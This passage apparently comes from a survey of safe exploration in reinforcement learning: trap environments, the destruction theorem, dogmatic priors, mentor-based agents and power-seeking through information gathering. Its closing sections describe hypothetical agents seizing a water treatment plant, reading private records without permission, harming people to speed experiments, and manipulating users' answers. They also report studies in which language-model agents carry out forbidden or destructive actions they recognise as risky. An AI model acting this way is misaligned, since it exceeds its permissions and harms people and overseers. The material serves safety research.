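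Ergodic environments allow much better guarantees. Leike cites a result by Peter Auer and colleagues for ergodic Markov decision processes with S states and A actions. After t steps, the regret of their method is at most proportional to dS√(At), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the environment's *diameter*, the number of steps an agent needs on average to get from one state to any other. Ignoring those factors, running the method four times as long doubles the bound on regret, so the bound on the average loss per step halves. But a trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

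Even when an agent can return from a bad state, a long way back can be almost as bad as a trap. If a robot needs ten steps without reward to get back to its workshop, it loses 65 per cent of its discounted value at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1 per cent at 0.999. Leike therefore uses a condition called *recoverability*. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows even the worst policy for a long time, then switches to the best one, has almost the same prospects as an agent that followed the best policy throughout. He proves that in recoverable environments, under some conditions on discounting, if an agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, its regret grows more slowly than time.

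Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming an ergodic environment is dangerous because a method that relies on this assumption ignores exactly those failures that are catastrophic. They point out that agents designed to keep regret low in ergodic environments will fall into traps if there are any. Other simplifying assumptions that researchers make often do little harm. For example, a method designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse with real noise.

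### The destruction theorem

Asymptotic optimality requires only that an agent eventually do as well as it still can from its current situation. This seems a more modest aim than low regret, since an agent in a trap may achieve it easily because all its actions may be equally bad. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that even this guarantee is dangerous. Under one assumption about the actual environment, their theorem implies that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become impossible to destroy.

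The theorem applies to any event, not just destruction. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. With probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

Suppose a robot works beside an old bridge that leads nowhere useful. The robot can cross at any time, but each crossing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing the bridge and destroying the robot. A sensible robot would stay off the bridge, but an asymptotically optimal one cannot. To see why, suppose it crosses ten times and then never again.

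A second environment could work exactly like the first until the eleventh crossing, then give the maximum reward at every step forever. A computer program can calculate this environment's probabilities too, so the robot's guarantee must also hold there. But the two environments look identical to a robot that has crossed only ten times, so it will behave the same way in both. In the second environment, it will therefore never make the one further crossing that would bring permanent maximum reward. Its value will stay below the best achievable value by a gap that never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

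The same reasoning rules out stopping after any number of crossings, so the robot must keep crossing the bridge as long as it remains available. Cohen and colleagues call this the "try everything" lemma. It covers every plan that a computer program could specify, followed for any fixed number of steps. The researchers extend it from single actions to longer plans by showing that if an agent carries out the first part of a plan infinitely often, it keeps reaching the point where one more step would complete the plan. The argument about the imagined environment then applies to that step.

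The chance that the robot survives N crossings is 0.999ᴺ, which is 37 per cent for 1,000 crossings, about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000, and zero for infinitely many.

The robot can avoid this outcome only if it can no longer reach the bridge, for instance because it has locked itself in a room for good. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They grant that the term would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself in the first place. But an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer do anything dangerous. They say staff at mental hospitals know that even a pen can give a person the means of self-destruction.

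They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because obvious definitions can fail. For example, an agent whose rewards have stopped forever might not be destroyed, because it might already have arranged for a copy of itself to continue on another machine. The theorem applies to any event, so readers can use whichever definition they prefer.

#### The "no heaven" assumption

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the actual environment has a value approaching the maximum. Without this assumption, a robot already receiving almost the maximum reward would have nothing to gain from the eleventh crossing, even in the imagined environment, so the contradiction would disappear. Under the assumption, the robot can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't eventually receive nearly the maximum for almost all of the future it cares about.

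Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving an agent nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent that recognized this could stop exploring, so the designers would in effect have frozen its policy. They also note that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the environment contains such a heaven.

A slightly weaker theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents covers dangers that recur in a positive fraction of all steps, such as a bridge that opens every hundredth step. It doesn't cover a bridge that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because such an agent can ignore opportunities that become so rare.

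Leike had already described the same dilemma informally. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure. He credits Toby Ord with the statement "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, which can stop exploring while still uncertain and so may not be asymptotically optimal. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

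A Bayes-optimal robot would weigh the possible gain from a crossing against the risk. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.5 per step, cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and is considering just one more crossing, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently reducing its reward to 0. The crossing is worth the risk only if it also has at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently raising the reward to 1. If the robot already gets 0.9 per step, it has nine times as much to lose as to gain, so the chance of success would have to be about 9 in 1,000. An agent therefore has less reason to take such risks when it is already doing well.

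The theorem doesn't show that a Bayes-optimal agent must eventually destroy itself, but that doesn't make such an agent safe. In Leike's example with the two directions, a Bayes-optimal agent that thinks the two environments equally likely has an even chance of ending up with nothing. An agent can also walk into a trap that its prior underweighted.

The theorem also does not cover an agent whose guarantee holds only for a smaller class of environments, because the proof requires the agent to do well in the imagined environment where the eleventh crossing leads to permanent maximum reward. A designer who excluded such environments from the guarantee could let the agent stop crossing. The theorem does not cover dangers that arise only once either, although they may be just as deadly.

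Finally, the theorem puts no limit on how long destruction might take. Suppose the robot tries to cross the bridge at step t with probability 1/t, which as before means about 14 attempts in a million steps. Its chance of having been destroyed by then is only about 1.4 per cent, and the expected number of attempts would reach 1,000 only after about 10⁴³⁴ steps. An agent that will be destroyed with probability 1 can therefore have a very long and productive life first. Cohen and colleagues argue that their result shows safe exploration to be a fundamental problem that won't disappear as AI improves. The result does show that full asymptotic optimality is the wrong guarantee to ask for in a dangerous world, but how soon an agent would be destroyed depends on how it explores.

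### A prior that prevents exploration

An agent with a dogmatic prior fails in the opposite way, by expecting disaster from anything new. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to build such a prior for almost any routine.

They start with an ordinary prior and choose a policy for the agent, such as staying in one room and sweeping the floor. They then describe a "hell" environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The dogmatic prior mixes hell and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

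With ε = 0.1, the agent starts out about 91 per cent sure of hell. Sweeping the floor gives it no evidence either way, because both parts of the prior predict the same results, so Bayes' rule leaves the 91 per cent unchanged. Suppose that sweeping is worth 0.2 per step. Leaving the room is worth nothing in hell, and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

(10/11 × 0) + (1/11 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

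The agent will therefore keep sweeping, even if walking out of the door would give it the maximum reward forever. In general, it will follow the routine whenever it expects the routine to be worth more than ε. If the expected value falls below ε, it may try something else, since it then has little to lose.

The agent learns to predict the results of sweeping, but never learns what lies outside the room. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. Depending on its prior, a Bayes-optimal agent might therefore do nothing for its whole life.

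An agent can be deterred from exploring even when its actual environment is ergodic, because its behaviour depends on which environments it considers possible. Hutter's optimality proof covers only agents that rule out non-ergodic environments, and Leike notes that even these can get stuck if their horizon is bounded. If recovery would take longer than that horizon, a temporary hell deters the agent as much as a permanent one.

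Even a prior meant to avoid arbitrary choices can be dogmatic. AIXI's prior gives more probability to environments that a shorter program can describe, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter show that some language gives AIXI a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, this language can run any ordinary program with at most four extra bits. They call such a language unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we require that a language translate easily into some reference language, we still have to choose the reference language.

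### How well do these extremes describe an advanced agent?

The destruction theorem has little bearing on agents that simply pursue a goal, because their goals wouldn't require them to try everything. A robot that wanted paperclips and understood bridges would assign almost no probability to its eleventh crossing bringing permanent maximum reward. It would expect to make more paperclips by staying off the bridge. It would have to try everything only if it had a built-in exploration rule, like those of BayesExp and Inq.

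Some simpler learning methods contain such a rule too. Under *ε-greedy* exploration, for example, an agent takes a random action on some share of its steps. If the robot by the bridge has two actions, crossing and staying, and picks one at random on 1 per cent of its steps, it will cross on 0.5 per cent of its steps. It will last 200,000 steps on average, which is a little over two days at one step per second. This method doesn't meet the theorem's definition of asymptotic optimality, since the robot never stops making random choices, but repeated exposure to a small risk destroys the robot in the same way. This is less of a problem in a simulation that restarts after every failure.

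A dogmatic prior is an extreme case too. It works because nothing the agent can observe while following its routine counts as evidence about what would happen if it stopped. An advanced agent would usually have such evidence, because it could read about or watch other agents that had left the room, run a simulation, or generalize from similar cases. The child who wondered about flying never had to jump, because he could see what happened to other things that fell. Such an agent could lose an exaggerated fear without taking the risk itself, if its prior let other agents' experience count as evidence about its own prospects.

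Indirect evidence is weakest for actions that nobody has taken before, such as releasing a new kind of organism. An advanced agent may be very reckless or very cautious about such actions, depending on how likely its prior makes a disaster. If it underestimates the risk, it may find out only when it is too late. An agent that overestimates the risk may never find out, so the agents that survive may remain too cautious for a long time.

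Even a well-informed agent is careful only about losses that matter to its own goal. The planner in the land example waited because the loss of the wilderness counted as −3. If the planner cared only about income from the building, and the building paid 4 in both worlds, building now would be worth 5 and waiting at most 4. The planner would then build at once, even though the wilderness still could not be restored.

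## How can an agent learn safely about irreversible actions?

In Leike's example with two directions, no learning method does well in both environments, because the agent's first move is irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and point out that any useful guarantee requires a further assumption. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every mistake. Researchers who reject it have to give the agent something else to rely on, and their methods differ mainly in what they provide.

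| Method | What the agent needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Stay where return is likely | Good probabilities for how the environment works |
| Expand from a safe area | A safe place to start, and a limit on how abruptly danger can appear |
| Plan for the worst plausible environment | A set of hypotheses that includes the true environment |
| Ask a mentor | Someone who avoids disasters, and a way to tell when to ask |

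### Staying where return is likely

Skiers avoid valleys with no lift out, and people learning to fly model helicopters stay low enough to land safely by switching off the motor. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this caution into a rule. The agent may be recalled at a random moment, and a plan is *δ-safe* if, judged by the agent's current beliefs, it could then get home with a probability of at least δ. Among δ-safe plans, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward, including a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states.

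The rule applies to whole plans instead of listing forbidden places, because the same place can be safe to visit once and dangerous to visit often. The old bridge in the earlier example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing on each crossing. At a safety level of 0.98, the robot could plan for 20 crossings, including the one that brings it home, but not for 21.

The agent also needs to know which way home is. Suppose a robot can jump down into a cellar with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and has no idea which is which. Both candidate environments contain a way home, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with probability δ across the candidate environments.

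They prove that deciding whether any δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their algorithm instead checks a stricter condition, which is much easier to calculate and penalizes the agent for uncertainty. Any plan that passes is δ-safe, but the algorithm also rejects some safe plans. In one small example, it treated a 20 per cent chance of getting stranded as 40 per cent.

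Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. They measured its learning as the drop in the entropy (uncertainty) of its beliefs about the terrain.

| Safety level | Fall in uncertainty about the terrain |
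|---|---|
| 0 (no safety rule) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much. The rule slowed planning from 1.6 seconds per step to about six at the 0.98 level. A level of 1 was impossible because real terrain always carried some chance of getting stranded.

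The guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. If the rover wrongly believes that it can climb 20-degree slopes, it will consider a crater safe and drive in. The guarantee also covers only one plan at a time, and the rover makes a new plan after every step. If an agent took the full 2 per cent risk allowed on each of 50 separate plans, its chance of never getting stranded would be only about 36 per cent. An agent that can still get home may also have done damage on the way. A robot that breaks a vase and returns to its charger has followed the rule, unless its designers also told it to protect vases.

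### Expanding from a safe area

An agent with no reliable map can start somewhere safe and work outwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm for this called SafeMDP. It assumes that every state has a safety value and that similar states have similar values. The agent can measure a state's value, with some error, by visiting it, but must visit only states whose values are above a fixed threshold.

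For example, suppose the agent knows that one square is at least 6 points above the threshold, and that the value can change by at most 2 points per metre. Every square within three metres must then be safe, even if the agent has never been there. SafeMDP allows the agent to enter such a square only if it can get there and back through squares already classified as safe. The agent measures the most uncertain square that it may enter and that could extend the safe area, then repeats the process.

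Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and maps all the territory it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The proof requires the agent to know exactly where each move will take it and to start from states that really are safe. Its assumption about how smoothly the safety value changes must also be right.

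Their test used a 120-metre by 70-metre area of Martian terrain with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area that the rover could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. The researchers also ran four simpler versions:

- A rover that avoided steep slopes but ignored the need to return soon ended up with no safe way to continue.
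- A rover that considered return routes but not slopes drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that followed both rules, but didn't aim for squares that would extend the safe area, stayed safe and explored only a small part of it.

However, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this run. The researchers tuned the model to the terrain, and they used narrower margins of error than their theorem requires because the full margins would have made the rover very cautious. The run is evidence that the method can work with realistic settings, at least on similar terrain.

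SafeMDP fails if danger appears more abruptly than it assumes, as when a narrow crack runs between two flat squares. The agent will also never visit a safe plateau on the far side of a ravine, even if there is something valuable there, and the guarantee doesn't require it to. A later paper, *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), also has the agent build up a set of safe actions from which it can return, but allows the agent's moves to have random results.

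The smoothness assumption fits hillsides better than computer commands. A one-character change can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes a whole disk. An agent that judged the two commands by how similar they look would get no warning. Its designers would need a different measure of similarity that puts the two commands far apart, and to find one they would already have to know a good deal about the danger.

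### Planning for the worst plausible environment

An agent can also guard against dangers that nobody has described to it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that adds candidate environments to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set.

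Suppose a robot considers three environments, with probabilities of 70, 27 and 3 per cent. Its usual routine is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new action is worth 1 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, so its expected value is about 0.92 and a Bayes-optimal robot would take it. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.95 would take it too, because the first two environments cover 97 per cent of the probability and the action is worth at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.98, the robot also has to consider the third environment, where the action is worth 0, so it keeps to its routine.

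A very pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave theirs a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, but assigns probabilities to a set of possible policies. At each step, it randomly draws one environment and one mentor policy from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if all its own options have a worst-case value of zero.

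Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent calling on the mentor goes to zero, and that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same position. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

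#### Respecting precedent

Their main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. This holds even if the designers never thought of the event, as long as a program with limited time and memory could in principle recognize it.

The proof uses an imaginary environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, and then never gives reward again. Until the event happens, the agent's observations can't distinguish the two environments, so the imaginary one's probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true one's. If β is high enough, the imaginary environment always remains in the agent's set. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or calls the mentor.

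This is the same construction as the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which trapped an agent in a pointless routine. Here it keeps the agent away from unprecedented events, but the mentor can still show the agent that some new things are worth doing.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the true environment starts with probability w, and the imaginary one starts with a fraction c of that, the chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/(cw). If w and c are both 0.01, keeping this bound below 1 per cent requires β above 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while beforehand, so that the agent comes to assign more probability to the true environment. If w rose almost to 1, β would only have to be above about 0.9999.

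The theorem has several limits. It assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. It doesn't distinguish bad events from good ones, so an agent that avoids causing the first disaster of some kind will also avoid producing the first cure for a disease. It allows the mentor to take the last step towards a disaster, even if the agent took all the earlier ones. Nobody can run the agent as defined except with very simple sets of hypotheses, though Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of its properties. They also cite an experiment that Chris Gaskett published in 2003, in which an agent that always assumed the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

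### Asking a mentor

In Leike's two environments, an agent that could watch someone else make the choice once would know what to do. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) builds a learning method on this idea. At the start of each interval, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and begins to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether its advisor might take that action in that state under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, it acts for itself. Otherwise it delegates the choice and learns from what the advisor does.

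The method requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action at least some small fraction of the time, but who can otherwise be quite bad at the task. Under these conditions, Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss, compared with following the best possible policy from the start, goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. If the agent's effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average loss falls by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

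Kosoy wrote that nobody had previously proved such a bound for an agent that avoids traps with human help or prior knowledge. But the proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows. The condition on the advisor is also strict, because if the advisor has even a small chance of walking into a particular trap, the agent's test no longer rules out the action that leads to it.

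If a person could recognize every risky action, Cohen and colleagues think it would be better to let the agent explore and have that person veto those actions, since this would interfere less with an otherwise successful agent. But they think a mentor in a complex environment may avoid some disasters only because the steps that would cause them are too complicated and unfamiliar to occur to anyone. Such a mentor might not recognize the danger when the agent took the first step.

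### Mentee

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. On most steps, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected value according to its beliefs. On the others, it lets the mentor choose, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more.

Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over the policies that its mentor might be following. It calculates how much it expects to learn about both from letting the mentor act for m steps, for every m. Its probability of deferring is

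Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min {1, (η/m) × G(m, k)},

where G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentorship, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant. The weights in front add up to 1, so the total is never more than 1. For a single step of mentorship, the weight is 1/2. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain 2 bits from that step, this term adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability of deferring.

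The formula closely resembles Inq's rule, but Mentee considers only what it would learn by watching the mentor, and it also counts information about how the mentor behaves.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, assuming that Mentee's horizon stays bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's actual policy. This happens because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, which is also why Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero.

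The other result is that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, its predictions about the mentor's policy must be nearly correct. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because it observes the results of its own actions. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would predict this and switch to it.

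Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 on three steps out of four, while a trap gave −30 on every step forever, so one step in a trap cancelled out about 40 steps at a dispenser. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee still lost some reward by deferring, because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to find its way back.

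The comparison favours Mentee, because it was the only learning agent with access to someone who knew where the traps were. Beating a mentor who wanders at random also isn't very hard. The test shows that a little expert help helps a lot in a dangerous environment, but it gives less evidence about whether Mentee's complicated rule for deferring is better than a simple one. Testing that would require giving the same mentor to an agent that deferred on, say, every fifteenth step.

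Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward like any other Bayesian agent, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it might generalize badly and enter a trap. The performance guarantee doesn't rule this out because, like asymptotic optimality, it covers only performance from the agent's current position. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is more careful because it also plans for the worst when it acts for itself.

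Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child might break an arm but not their neck. By the time the parents stop doing this, the child should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Deciding when to ask

An agent that always asks its mentor what to do is as safe as the mentor, but it never becomes useful on its own. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how far an agent can cut down on asking when it has to act in a long series of situations. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole series without catastrophe.

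This is a much stricter standard than a low average risk. Suppose an agent starts at step 2 and has a 1/t chance of causing a catastrophe at step t. By step 1,000, its average risk per step is below 0.7 per cent and still falling, but its chance of having avoided a catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. A learning method whose average risk falls to zero can therefore still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

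Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. This holds even when they assume *local generalization*, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in a similar one. Formally, they assume the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

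The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that makes both how often the agent asks for help and its total extra risk, compared with the mentor, go to zero as the series gets longer. The agent never has to try a dangerous action or observe how risky its actions were. They conclude that an agent that could learn a class of policies where catastrophes are impossible can also learn that class where they are possible, provided it can ask for help.

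Their 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also collect reward. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does its rate of asking, even when the number of possible states is infinite. The agent and mentor both start from the same state, so an agent that fell into a trap early would fail this comparison, although it could pass Mentee's. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment where nobody resets it after a mistake.

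Learning this way can be extremely slow. The bound on total regret grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may learn faster in practice, but a real situation can easily need more than ten numbers to describe it.

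The agent also depends on the mentor's competence and availability. An agent judged against its mentor has no guarantee of avoiding the mentor's mistakes, and help may arrive too late. Moldovan and Abbeel give a communication delay of 16.6 minutes for a Mars rover, which is one reason the rover has to judge slopes for itself.

### Language-model agents

These methods were mostly meant for agents that start out knowing very little. But an agent built on a large language model has been trained on text that describes many accidents, so it doesn't need to wipe a disk to learn that a certain command wipes disks. More often, the problem is that it doesn't use this knowledge when it acts.

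An AI agent's mistakes can be as permanent as a rover's. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it cannot undo a file deletion, an email or a payment that has already gone through. The survey counts two pioneering agent safety benchmarks in 2023 and describes a large, fragmented collection by early 2026.

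*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models knew that particular actions were dangerous, whether they could spot the same dangers in a record of an agent's work, and whether they avoided them when acting as agents themselves. When asked directly, the models often answered correctly that a command to delete every file on a computer is dangerous. But they were likely to miss such a risk in a record, or even to carry out the action when they were the agent. More capable models showed the same pattern, as did DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

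The gap between recognizing a hazard and avoiding it also appears in planning. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on household hazards, some of which depended on what else was in the room. The best models recognized unsafe single actions more than 90 per cent of the time but found it substantially harder to avoid hazards in long plans. Not every household hazard is irreversible, so this is only indirect evidence about permanent mistakes.

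One possible explanation is that a model prefers whatever action the software allows. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested three open-weight models, with between 24 and 32 billion parameters, in a simulated workspace where they handled code repositories, data and access rights. Each model either judged a proposed action or chose the next one itself. To separate what is possible from what is permitted, the main condition used actions that would work but that the stated policy forbade. The paper concludes that a model's judgment that an action should be blocked often fails to control what it does.

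None of these experiments shows how the strongest systems of late 2026 behave, since they used older or fairly small models, or mixed several kinds of risk. They also tested whether agents avoid dangers they could already recognize. An agent that must learn about an unfamiliar tool whose effects no text describes faces the harder problem that the theoretical work addresses.

The proposed remedies resemble the older methods. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* adds a separate verifier that criticizes each proposed action. Another component first rewrites the task details as a more abstract description, because models recognize risks better in that form. The verifier is a little like a mentor, although it may miss the same risks as the agent if both are similar models.

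Designers can also label actions by whether anyone can reverse them, which is the subject of *Can You Undo It?* (2026). Such labels would let an agent experiment freely with reversible actions and ask before taking any others. The agent would not have to work out which actions are reversible, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover did from its map. An agent might also learn some of the labels by observation. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order of events. If intact vases always come before broken ones, the agent can infer that breaking a vase is irreversible, though the method has no formal guarantee.

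### Where the knowledge comes from

These methods all replace some of the agent's first-hand exploration with prior knowledge, slower learning or someone else's experience. The rover relies on its beliefs about slopes, SafeMDP takes time to measure safe ground that borders unknown terrain, and Mentee watches a mentor who already knows where the traps are. The agent still has a reason to gather information, but it does more of this by measuring from a distance, reading and asking.

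This works less well for an action unlike anything anyone has done or seen. A mentor can advise against it but can't say from experience what would happen, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid it. If the action might be very valuable, somebody eventually has to decide whether to take the risk.

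## When does gathering information become a way of seeking power?

A rover can learn about a slope by measuring it from a distance, without changing it. Other ways of learning require influence over people or machines, or increase the agent's influence over them. An observer often can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it wants this influence only to learn or also for other purposes.

### From watching to taking control

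Suppose an AI agent manages a farm and wants to know whether something in the town's water is stunting its crops. It could compare the crops' growth with the water company's published readings. This affects nobody else, but hot weather might change both the water and the crops, so the agent could easily blame the wrong cause. A small experiment would be more reliable. If the agent gives one plot tap water and a similar plot rainwater, both have the same weather, so a difference in growth is good evidence about the water. The experiment may ruin part of a harvest, but the harvest belongs to the farm.

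Neither method would show which chemical is responsible. The agent might find the answer in the company's private test results, which it could read with or without permission. It could also take over the treatment plant and change one chemical at a time. That would probably settle the question, but the town's drinking water would then depend on the agent's experiments.

Control helps an agent learn. If the agent sets a chemical's level itself, it knows that the weather didn't set it. It can also try levels that the company has never used and so has no records of. An agent can therefore have a reason to take control of something just to find out how it works.

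Experiments can also do terrible harm to others. In Russell's cancer example, which Thorstad quotes, a system begins harmlessly by reading the whole biomedical literature within hours and proposing millions of compounds that might work. Nobody has tested these compounds, so it can't find the answer by reading, and someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, so many people would die during slow trials. The system then gives everyone tumours so that it can test the compounds faster. It would have no reason to do this if it could simulate the trials accurately.

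### If someone handed over the answer

One way to tell information-seeking from power-seeking is to ask whether the agent would still want access if someone gave it the answer. Suppose the farm currently expects to earn 60. If the agent knew which chemical was harmful, it could filter it out and earn 90. If it also ran the treatment plant, it could do without the filter and earn 100. Taking over the plant is therefore worth 40 to an agent that doesn't know the answer, but only 10 to one that does.

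More generally, let V₀ be the best expected result with neither the answer nor access, V₁ the best with the answer alone, and V₂ the best with access, which also provides the answer. Then

V₂ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁).

The first bracket is the value of the information, and the second is what access is worth to an agent that already has the information. If taking over the plant would cost the agent 20, it would do so only if it didn't already know the answer. The company could therefore remove the incentive for a takeover by publishing its test results, even though the agent would still have some use for the plant.

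Control can also substitute for information. Suppose the robot at the junction, which doesn't know which corridor leads to the workshop, finds a lever that opens a way into the workshop from both corridors. If pulling the lever and reading the map take no time, the robot can make ten paperclips after doing either, compared with an average of five if it guesses. Either one is therefore worth five paperclips, but once the robot has one, the other is worth nothing. Similarly, an agent that ran the treatment plant could remove every suspect chemical without learning which one was to blame. Uncertainty can therefore give an agent a reason to seek control even if it has no interest in learning.

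An agent that has been given an answer may still want access so that it can check the answer, or because it expects to have new questions later. The test should therefore be whether the agent would still want access if it got reliable answers to all the questions it will face. Some information, such as a password, also gives access directly. If power is defined broadly as the ability to achieve many goals, any useful information adds to an agent's power, so the test only separates information from other kinds of control.

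An agent can also pass the test and still be dangerous, because the test shows why an agent wants access but not what it would do to get it. Russell's system, for example, would pass because it would have no further use for human subjects if someone gave it the cure.

#### Finding out and changing the answer

An agent that learns by asking people questions may be able to influence their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* studies agents that learn what to maximize while acting. It calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent can't manipulate it, and compares such learning to Bayesian updating. In one example, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and gets a reward when the user enters it correctly, so it has a reason to tell the user the password.

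Suppose an agent thinks a customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and her answer to a question will be right 80 per cent of the time. Its probability for tea will rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.2 with equal chance, so on average it stays at 0.5. The average is the same for any question if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If the agent can predict that its questions will leave it 90 per cent sure of tea on average, it is either misreading the answers or changing what the customer wants.

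### The alarm environment

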